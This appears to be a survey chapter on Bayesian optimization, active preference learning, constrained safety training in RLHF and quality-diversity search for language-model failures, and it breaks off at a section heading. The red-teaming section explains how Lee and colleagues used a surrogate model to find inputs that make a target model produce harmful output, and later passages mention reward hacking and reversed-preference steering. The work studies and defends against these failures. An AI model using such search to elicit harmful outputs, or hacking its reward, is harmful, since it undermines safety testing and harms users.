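Brochu and colleagues tested ways of choosing which images to compare when adjusting the surface appearance of computer-generated objects, which depends on settings that interact in confusing ways. Five people searched for a target image among 38 materials by repeatedly saying which of two images looked more like it. One of the two was always the current favourite. When the program chose the other at random, people needed 18.4 comparisons on average. Choosing the material that the surrogate was least certain about reduced this only to 17.9, while choosing by expected improvement reduced it to 8.6. Many of the comparisons under the first two methods must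 have involved materials that were nothing like the target.

González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, objected that choosing by expected improvement is greedy and can get stuck on options that do well early. They combined the Gaussian process with ideas from *dueling bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Their surrogate predicts the winner of every possible duel, and the best option is the one most likely to beat a random opponent. To keep exploring, one of their methods randomly draws one plausible set of preferences from the surrogate and enters the option that ranks highest under those preferences in the next duel.

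### What an answer is worth

Suppose an engineer can ask someone to compare one of two pairs of replies. The reward model gives the first reply in pair A a 0.58 chance of winning, and the first reply in pair B a 0.98 chance. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, measured in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.98 bits for pair A and 0.14 bits for pair B. An engineer who wants to learn about the person's preferences should ask about A, because the answer about B is almost certain in advance.

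Mistakes lower both numbers. If people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, they give the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, so noise accounts for $H(0.05) = 0.29$ bits of the uncertainty in any answer. Subtracting this from the uncertainty of the noisy answers leaves 0.70 bits for A and 0.07 for B.

This calculation assumes that the person has a definite preference that the model doesn't know. González and colleagues point out that an answer can also be unpredictable because the two options are about equally good, in which case asking again doesn't make it more predictable. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for each of two pairs. For the first pair, every plausible version of the model predicts 0.5, so the answer can't distinguish between them. For the second, half the versions predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, so the answer gives $1 - H(0.9) = 0.53$ bits of information. They therefore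 explore by choosing the pair whose predicted probability varies most across plausible versions of the model.

### How far this reached RLHF

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that brought learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted three reward networks, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see, and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most.

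Christiano and colleagues describe this rule as similar to 2014 work on active reward learning by Christian Daniel and colleagues, whose 2015 follow-up has "acquisition function" in its title. This is the clearest documented link to Bayesian optimization. They cite Brochu's work only in a list of papers that used human preferences outside reinforcement learning, and most of their method follows earlier papers on reinforcement learning from preferences. The choice formula comes from older work in psychology and statistics, and both Brochu and Christiano compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. RLHF therefore developed mostly separately from Bayesian optimization, though it borrowed one component.

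On some tasks, that component led to worse learning than choosing pairs at random, and Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation. Continuing to ask questions throughout training mattered more. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the program that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless identical volleys.

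Asking for fewer comparisons would also have saved little money. About 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, so halving the number would have saved $18. The computing cost about $25. The standard method for language models later treated comparisons as a fixed data set.

### Tests that must not go wrong

Some tests are dangerous to run. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause published in 2015, searches for the best setting while avoiding any whose result would fall below a safety threshold. Its applications included electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt the patient. The algorithm starts from at least one setting known to be safe. It then tests only settings that are safe with high probability according to its surrogate, and gives priority to those that might be the best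 or might extend the known safe region.

To extend the region, SafeOpt needs an assumed limit on how fast the result can change. Suppose the threshold is 0, the result at one tested setting is at least 3, and the assumed limit is a change of 2 per unit on the dial. SafeOpt then treats every setting within 1.5 units of the tested one as safe. If the true limit is 4 per unit, the result at the edge of that region could be as low as −3.

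The guarantee also requires the function to be as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes and the measurement noise to be bounded. Even then, it holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach through safe ones, which may not be the best overall. It is still much stricter about safety than the constrained methods in Safety Gym, which learned about unsafe events by causing them.

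Nobody knows such a limit for a language model. Adding the word "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse the model's behaviour. Two of SafeOpt's inventors have since worked on alignment, Gotovos on personalization and Krause on preference data. They brought methods for choosing questions efficiently, but without SafeOpt's safety guarantee.

### Red-teaming with a limited number of queries

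Red-teaming is closer to the problem Bayesian optimization was designed for, since each test of a large model takes compute and the tester can't see inside the model. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Deokjae Lee and colleagues (2023) start with a large pool of possible user inputs. A classifier scores how harmful the target model's responses are, and a Gaussian process learns to predict an input's score from its numerical representation. The acquisition function then picks the inputs to try next. One version of the method also edits inputs from the pool.

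Predicting which inputs will cause failures helps when failures cluster. Suppose one input in a hundred makes the model misbehave. A tester who tries 1,000 inputs at random will find about ten failures. If the first 200 reveal a topic on which one input in five causes a failure, and the tester draws the other 800 from that topic, they will find about 160 more.

Those 160 might all be versions of the same fault, so Lee and colleagues also penalize inputs that resemble earlier successes. On dialogue, text continuation and image generation, their method found more failures, and more varied ones, than earlier methods with the same number of queries. However, it can only find failures triggered by inputs in its pool or small edits to them, and the classifier is a proxy for harm. Quality-diversity search later made variety the main aim.

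### Too many dimensions

Lee's method works by choosing from a list. Searching everything a language model could say, or every setting of its parameters, is much harder. Brochu and colleagues quote a classical result on the number of tests needed to guarantee a result within $\epsilon$ of the best, for a function of $d$ variables that each run from 0 to 1. If the function changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the number is

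$$\left(\frac{C}{2\epsilon}\right)^d$$

With $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this means 100 tests for two variables and a million for six. Bayesian optimization gives up the guarantee and relies on smoothness to do well on average. But smoothness also helps less in higher dimensions. Under the correlation formula above, two points a typical distance apart in a unit square have a correlation of about 0.85. In a 60-dimensional unit cube, the correlation is about 0.007, so a test at one point gives almost no information about the other. To learn more from each test, the engineer would have to assume that the function changes far more slowly or depends on only a few directions.

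Bayesian optimization still suits alignment when the search is over a few settings outside the language model. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sought to spread the reward model's single score for a response over its individual tokens. They had several estimates of each token's contribution and had to choose how to weight them. Testing each set of weights required a short training run, so they limited the search to 25 sets. They spread the first five across the range of possible weights and used a Gaussian process to choose the other 20.

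With weights for two kinds of estimate, the tuned model's answers beat the original model's 56 per cent of the time on one data set and 65 per cent on another, compared with 49 and 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. Adding a third kind lowered these to 51 and 60 per cent. The extra estimate may have been poor, but adding even one dimension also makes the search much harder with only 25 trials.

### Which responses to compare

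A language model can write any number of responses to a prompt, so someone must choose which two to show a judge. *D-optimal design*, an older method from statistics, chooses the tests that leave the smallest volume of plausible parameter values. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists several adaptations of it to preference data. Most recent methods that collect comparisons during training instead add an exploration bonus to a DPO-style objective, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

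Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing the pair. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote a response, and an ensemble of small networks estimated the quality of each and the uncertainty of that estimate. A large language model served as judge. They used the resulting data to tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. These are the improvements in average benchmark score for seven of the methods:

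| How the pair was chosen | Tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best response and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

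InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, and all three did worse than random selection for tuning. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as they were designed to, but DPO learns from the contrast between a good response and a bad one, and two good responses offer little contrast. In the earlier example, DeltaUCB would select pair B, whose answer carries only 0.14 bits. The language model can still learn a lot about how to write from that pair, even though the answer is so predictable that it tells the engineer almost nothing about people.

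With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better tuned model than 60,000 random ones. Whether this saves money depends on the price of a label, because Melikidze and colleagues generated 30 responses for every prompt, which takes far more computing than generating two. They claim to save only on annotation. The method in the last row of the table is a harder problem for active selection. It needs no judge or surrogate because it assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and it produced the best tuned model of all. But it did badly at training reward models, and it lost much of its advantage when they replaced DPO with other tuning methods.

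The strongest evidence for active questioning comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating both it and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the winner of every possible pair. The judge saw the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most, the same rule that Christiano and González used. When asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the model might write "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would be pointless to compare, and the rule chose "positive" and "Neutral." instead.

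With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the model continuously, which beat ordinary RLHF even when the pairs were chosen at random. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but they extrapolate from curves fitted to at most 200,000. The judge was a larger reward model trained on human choices, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people who get tired or disagree.

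Choosing uncertain pairs worked here but failed in the other study, probably because the DeepMind team trained a reward model on the answers and then tuned the language model partly on other pairs, including the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. In the DPO experiment, the same pairs had to serve both purposes.

### Reward models with doubts

A surrogate's uncertainty can also protect against overoptimization. To apply Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse, engineers must know which estimates are unreliable. A Bayesian reward model is meant to identify them by giving each score an error bar that widens for responses unlike its training data. Adam Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that using such error bars reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

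The error bars help only if they are *calibrated*, so that, for example, predictions made with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. A Gaussian process is less certain the farther a point is from earlier tests, and its uncertainty estimates are reliable if the smoothness assumption is right. Networks in an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons, so they can make the same mistake. If they all overrate long answers, the ensemble will give those answers high scores with little uncertainty. In a 2024 paper, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested reward model ensembles and found that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

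Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built the uncertainty into a single network. Their reward model reads $N$ examples of somebody's preferences along with a new pair of responses, and estimates a probability distribution for the chance that this person would prefer the first. Training penalizes the KL divergence of this distribution from a uniform one, with weight $\lambda/N$. They proved that for a pair in which the first response won, the best average prediction is

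$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 0.92 after one example and 0.994 after 16. An ordinary reward model can always reduce its training loss on such a pair by moving the two scores further apart, but here the best gap is finite, at 2.4 points after one example and 5.1 after 16. Hong and his co-authors say the finite gap prevents overoptimization. It prevents overconfidence about the training pairs, but the theorem doesn't show that the scores are right for unfamiliar responses, and Gao and colleagues blamed errors on those responses for most of the loss.

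More usefully, people can steer the model without retraining it. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2 per cent with no examples, so the steerable model has little advantage when preferences are typical, but it does better when they are unusual. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in two tests of helpfulness and safety, the model followed the reversed preferences up to 89 per cent of the time. That included scoring the more harmful or dishonest response higher, so whoever supplies the examples has a great deal of control.

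### A few questions for one person

AI judges can label data at low cost, but they can't know for certain what a particular user prefers. Only the user can say, and they won't answer many questions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this case called UserAlign. A language model writes 20 answers to the user's question, and the user compares them two at a time. Each comparison is between the current favourite, as in Brochu's study, and the answer that could most plausibly beat it. The process stops when no remaining answer could be much better than the favourite.

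UserAlign represents each answer by 64 numbers and assumes that the user's liking for it is a weighted sum of them. This assumption is much stronger than the general smoothness it replaces, which would be useless in 64 dimensions. The method also treats every choice the user makes as free of error, so each comparison permanently rules out all the weights that disagree with it, and one careless click can eliminate the best answer. If all 20 answers are equally likely to be the favourite, finding it takes at least 4.3 bits, or five perfect yes-or-no questions. A version that allowed for mistakes needed far more questions.

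In a study with 960 people, Pădurean and colleagues measured how often users preferred the selected answer to the language model's default one. For questions about food, users following their own tastes preferred the selected answer 86 per cent of the time after ten comparisons with UserAlign, and 77 per cent after ten randomly chosen comparisons. When users were asked to play a described character, the rates were 89 and 78 per cent. For images, which the method described with 512 numbers, UserAlign's advantage nearly disappeared when users followed their own tastes. After 20 comparisons, the rates were 82 per cent with UserAlign and 79 per cent with random comparisons, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

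## Constraints in language model training, 2023 to 2026

A well-chosen pair of responses makes a human judgment more informative, but the judge may still be assessing helpfulness and harm at once. A detailed answer to someone planning a burglary is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and a person asked only which is better has to decide how to weigh the two. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. They used the harm judgments to train a measure of harm, which let them set a limit on it without the simulator that Safety Gym had relied on.

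### Separate labels for help and harm

Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. They used the harmlessness comparisons to train a *cost model*, which scores how harmful a response is.

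Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they don't show where harm begins. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix the zero point. Their cost model $C$ also has to predict the label of each response $y$:

$$P(y \text{ is unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C(y)}}$$

A response with a cost of 0 is on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a cost of 2 means an 88 per cent chance that a crowdworker would call it unsafe.

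Their stated goal was to maximize average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. That makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, and a Lagrange multiplier rises or falls during training, as it did for the warehouse robot.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round they collected new labels, retrained the reward and cost models and tuned the language model again. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed faults. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness in human comparisons,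 which on the usual scale means people would prefer its response to the original model's about 89 per cent of the time.

This is partly because crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69 per cent of helpfulness judgments and 67 per cent of safety judgments, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less.

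The evidence for the multiplier itself is weaker. Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more sacrificed one goal to the other, while weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Paternain and colleagues had proved that, in theory, the right fixed weight leads to the same trade-off as the right budget, and the comparison included no weight between 2 and 5. It therefore shows only that a good weight is hard to guess. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to multimodal models, which handle more than text.

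### Why one multiplier is enough

A robot's action changes where it will be next, so its average reward is a complicated function of its action probabilities. In standard RLHF, an episode is a single response, so average reward and average cost are weighted sums of the response probabilities. Subtracting the KL penalty makes the objective *concave*, meaning it curves downward like a dome. Maximizing a concave objective under a limit on a weighted sum, such as average cost, is a convex problem, which solvers handle reliably.

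The theory also needs *Slater's condition*, which holds when some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget. There is then a multiplier $\lambda$ for which the constrained problem can be solved by replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost, and finding the best policy without the constraint. The tilt formula for KL-penalized rewards, applied to $r - \lambda c$, gives that policy.

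Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two responses to a prompt. Response A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and response B has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. Let $\beta = 1$. Then

$$\pi_\lambda(A) = \frac{e^{2-\lambda}}{e^{2-\lambda} + e^{1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda - 1}}$$

Without a constraint, $\lambda$ is zero and A has a probability of 0.73. Only A has a cost, so the average cost is also 0.73. If the budget is 0.25, the multiplier has to be $1 + \log 3$, or about 2.10.

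A computer can find this number by repeatedly halving an interval, because the average cost never rises as the multiplier increases. If the interval runs from 0 to 4, the computer first tries a multiplier of 2, which is slightly too low and gives an average cost of 0.27. It then tries 3, which is higher than necessary and gives 0.12, so it continues between 2 and 3.

The KL penalty also gives each multiplier a single best policy. Without it, every mixture of A and B would be equally good at a multiplier of 1, the same difficulty Calvo-Fullana and colleagues described.

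Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, built a training method on this result. For a single cost with budget $d$, the multiplier they look for minimizes

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda d$$

where $x$ is a prompt. The slope of $g$ is the budget minus the average cost of the best policy at that multiplier, so if the constraint matters, the lowest point is where the cost exactly meets the budget. The formula needs only the scores of responses from the reference model. Engineers can therefore find the multiplier first and train the language model once, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts both together. With several constraints, there is one multiplier for each.

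Huang and colleagues also define the budget as a required improvement over the reference model. A constant added to every score for a prompt then cancels out, so the cost model's zero point no longer matters.

An exact solution to the constrained problem can still be unsafe. In the example, the policy meets its budget but gives response A a quarter of the time. Reducing that to one time in a thousand requires a multiplier of 7.9, and no finite multiplier reduces it to zero. A budget of zero violates Slater's condition because no policy in the example has a cost below zero.

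### When the policy is a neural network

The proof treats the probability of each response as a separate variable. A neural network can't set these probabilities separately, because changing a parameter to make one response less likely also affects many others. The problem is no longer concave in the parameters, and training may stop well short of the policy in the formula.

Adjusting the policy and the multiplier together can also cause the swings seen in Safety Gym. Even if the average over the whole run converges, the last model, which is the one developers release, may not. In an example from *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026), a policy chose between two responses and could give the first at most 30 per cent of the time. The standard method kept oscillating with the step sizes they used.

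Their remedy is to predict the next step and correct for it. In the version for language models, the multiplier responds to

$$2\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1}$$

instead of $\Delta_k$, the current excess over the budget. This equals the current excess plus its latest change. Summed over the run, the changes add up to the latest excess minus the first one, so the multiplier depends on the running total of excesses and also on the current one. The second part is the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues had borrowed from control engineering, though Li and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the multiplier and derive it from the theory of two-player optimization.

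Li and colleagues proved that the last policy converges to the exact solution if response probabilities can vary freely. For neural networks, they proved only that it ends up near the best policy the network can represent, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update. They then tuned Alpaca-7B and reported higher reward and better safety scores than with the standard method. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, with a learning rate about five times that of Safe RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that the new method is more robust, but not that it is needed in ordinary training.

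Later theory drops other simplifications. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a continuing sequence instead of a single response, so each response affects later ones, as a robot's actions do. Its algorithms converge without fitting a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the safe exploration problem of 2019 as it arises in some methods of this kind, which learn by collecting human feedback on slightly altered versions of the policy. Those versions may be harmful to the people reading their responses. The paper's algorithm keeps every policy used in training within the limits with high probability.

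### Setting the price without training

Another way to avoid the difficulties of training is to leave the network unchanged. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), calculates the multiplier in advance by scoring 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and using bisection. It then answers each new prompt by best-of-n sampling, returning whichever of 20 responses has the highest $r - \lambda c$.

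The multiplier is only an estimate, and the prompts that users write may differ from those 2,000. The researchers therefore recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the range. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as they tightened the budget:

| Budget for average cost | Multiplier | Average cost achieved |
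|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | budget out of reach |

The first budget has no effect because picking the highest-reward response already meets it. Near −4.5, the multiplier rises sharply because LARA is picking almost the safest of the 20 responses every time. Selection can't produce a response the model didn't write, so meeting a budget of −5 would require training or many more samples.

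Safe RLHF, which trains the model, gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA was the best of the methods that leave the model unchanged. When separate reward and cost models rated the responses, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a trained method based on DPO, and about as harmless. LARA takes more compute to run because it generates 20 responses for every answer.

GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave about the same ratings at multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one quality, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but another explanation is that the responses may have been safer only as measured by cost models. Different cost models were used to select and rate the responses, but both were trained on labels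 collected by researchers at Peking University.

### Errors in the cost model

A cost model is a proxy for harm, just as a reward model is a proxy for quality. When Dai and colleagues trained one on data from all three rounds, it agreed with people 70 per cent of the time about which of two responses was more harmful, and 86 per cent of the time about whether a response was safe. These figures are for ordinary test data, but training a language model against the cost model should lead to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models.

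*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) identifies a fault in how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. When two responses are both safe but one is slightly worse, comparing them raises the cost of the worse one. If a response loses several such comparisons, its cost can rise above zero despite its safe label, as the paper shows with an example of only five responses. Training then penalizes the language model for a harmless answer. The paper also replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty, because the multiplier guarantees only average safety and can make training unstable.

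### Safe on average

A limit on average cost allows very safe responses to offset dangerous ones. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, treats every negative cost as zero, so a response gets no credit for being safer than necessary. The penalty weight can only rise during training, up to a fixed maximum.

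Two models were tuned on the same data, and a cost model and GPT-4 each judged their responses. GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
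| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Llama model tuned with Safe RLHF, safe responses clearly compensated for unsafe ones in the average cost, which was far below zero even though nearly a quarter of responses were unsafe. RePO improved safety on both models and slightly raised their average reward, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it. But RePO penalizes unsafe responses without ruling them out, and 4 to 9 per cent of responses were still unsafe even according to the cost model used in its training.

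Sampling error is a separate weakness, because a model may meet its budget on the training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts for a final test. They first train the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost. They then measure its excess over the budget on $m$ held-out responses and calculate an upper bound:

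$$U = \bar{g} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the average excess, $s$ its standard deviation, and $t$ a constant that depends on the required confidence. If $U$ is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose a model's average cost is 0.2 below the budget, with a standard deviation of 3. At 95 per cent confidence, $U$ is about 0.05 with 400 responses, so the model fails the test, and about −0.04 with 1,000, so it passes. The algorithm can therefore reject a safe model for lack of data, which is a sensible way to err.

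The guarantee still covers only the average cost, as measured by the cost model. It is also harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF, because these researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons. Without safety labels, a cost of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

To control rare, severe harm, the constraint has to depend on more of the cost distribution than its average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the tuned model with the reference model at every *quantile*. For example, the 0.9 quantile is the cost that 90 per cent of responses don't exceed. Their constraint is

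$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the two models' costs at quantile $q$, $w$ sets how much each quantile counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Engineers who worry about the worst responses can put all the weight on the highest quantiles.

With equal weights, a large improvement in some responses can still compensate for worse results in others. Suppose three responses from the reference model have costs of −2, 0 and 2, and three from the tuned model have costs of −32, 0 and 3. The formula ignores quantiles where the tuned model does worse, so the average improvement is 10 even though the worst response has become worse. The researchers' guarantee of lower risk applies only if the tuned model does no worse at any quantile.

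The experiments fit this reasoning. The researchers tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and their cost model classified 93 per cent of its responses as safe after Safe RLHF, 92 per cent after equal weighting, and 97 per cent after weighting only the highest quantiles, which made the responses somewhat less helpful. The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on. GPT-4o-mini rated the tail-weighted model's response better than Safe RLHF's in 29 per cent of comparisons and worse in 25 per cent, with the rest tied. Each of those rates varied by about 7 points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of better protection against unfamiliar attacks.

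### What developers use

Outside these experiments, standard RLHF generally trains one reward model for both helpfulness and safety, though some developers train two and combine their scores, as Chittepu and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. Meta described one such rule when it released Llama 2 in 2023. The safety score served as the reward if the prompt was likely to elicit unsafe responses or the response had a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score served as the reward. The rule applies to each response separately, so an unusually safe answer can't make up for a dangerous one, but people have to choose the threshold.

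OpenAI published a method called rule-based rewards in 2024. A language model checks each response against short written statements, such as "the refusal sounds judgmental", and the method adds a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward. Engineers can change a rule without collecting thousands of new comparisons. However, because the total is still a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh a broken rule.

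OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, uses firmer language. Under the October 2026 version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A firm boundary resembles the limit on every response that Dai and colleagues first wrote down and then relaxed. No amount of helpfulness justifies crossing it. In the example with two responses, a boundary that forbids A would require A's probability to be zero, which the multiplier method can only approach.

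Written boundaries are also easier for outsiders to examine, because anyone can read a rule and object to it. A budget has meaning only on the scale of a particular cost model. The LARA experiments used a budget of −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, and a user could not tell from either number what the model may say.

A written rule affects a model's behaviour only through training or through checks around the model. Safe RLHF also had written rules. Its 14 categories of harm guided the crowdworkers, whose labels trained the cost model. Errors can enter at each of those steps. Dai and colleagues also recommended checks before and after the model responds. A filter that withholds responses can enforce a limit on every response, but only as accurately as it recognizes harm.

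OpenAI documents the boundaries and says it is exploring training methods that teach models why its principles matter. It has not made public how the boundaries enter the rewards for its current models. Outsiders also cannot tell whether other companies trained their strongest models under a harm budget, with fixed weights or by some other method. The experiments by Dai, Peng, Li, Chittepu and their colleagues all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

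## Quality-diversity search for model failures, 2015 to 2026

A firm limit on a model's behaviour helps only if developers can find the inputs that make the model break it. They need to find many such inputs, because fixing one fault may leave others in place. *Quality-diversity search*, a branch of evolutionary computation, looks for a collection of solutions that differ in chosen ways, each as good as possible of its kind. Researchers first used it on robots and small neural networks. Since 2024, red-teamers have used it to collect language models' failures.

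### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Novelty search rewards solutions only for being different. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that also makes solutions of the same kind compete on quality. The user first chooses a measure of performance and a few *descriptors*, which are features that vary between solutions, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid of cells.

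The algorithm scores some random solutions and puts each into the cell that matches its descriptors, keeping only the best one per cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, makes a changed copy, and measures the copy's performance and descriptors. It stores the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the solution already there, and otherwise discards the copy.

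Suppose a tester wants arithmetic questions that a language model gets wrong. The descriptors are the topic (money, time or distance) and the phrasing (plain, or with an irrelevant number added), giving six cells. A question's performance is the share of ten attempts that the model gets wrong.

| Step | New question | Cell | Wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | What do 7 pens at €1.35 cost? | money, plain | 10% | stored |
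| Start | How many minutes is it from 9:50 to 11:15? | time, plain | 20% | stored |
| 1 | How many minutes is it from 23:50 to 01:15? | time, plain | 40% | replaces the occupant |
| 2 | What do 7 pens at €1.35 cost in a shop with 12 shelves? | money, extra number | 30% | fills an empty cell |
| 3 | How many minutes does bus 12 take from 23:50 to 01:15? | time, extra number | 60% | fills an empty cell |
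| 4 | What do 8 pens at €1.35 cost? | money, plain | 0% | discarded |

Two numbers summarise the grid. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain a solution, here four out of six, or 67 per cent. The *QD-score* is the sum of the scores of all stored solutions, here 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.4. A search for the single hardest question would have kept only the one about the bus. A weakness of the QD-score is that ten cells that score 0.1 count as much as one that scores 1.

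Each solution competes only with the occupant of its own cell. Mouret and Clune took this from a 2011 algorithm by Lehman and Stanley, who had pointed out that you learn little about the fastest butterfly from a single speed contest that bears can enter. Local competition also lets weak solutions survive, and their descendants may do well elsewhere in the grid. When Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns, they traced the ancestors of four of the best and found that the lineages often passed through distant regions of the grid. MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone, though Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary.

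### Why a robot needs more than one gait

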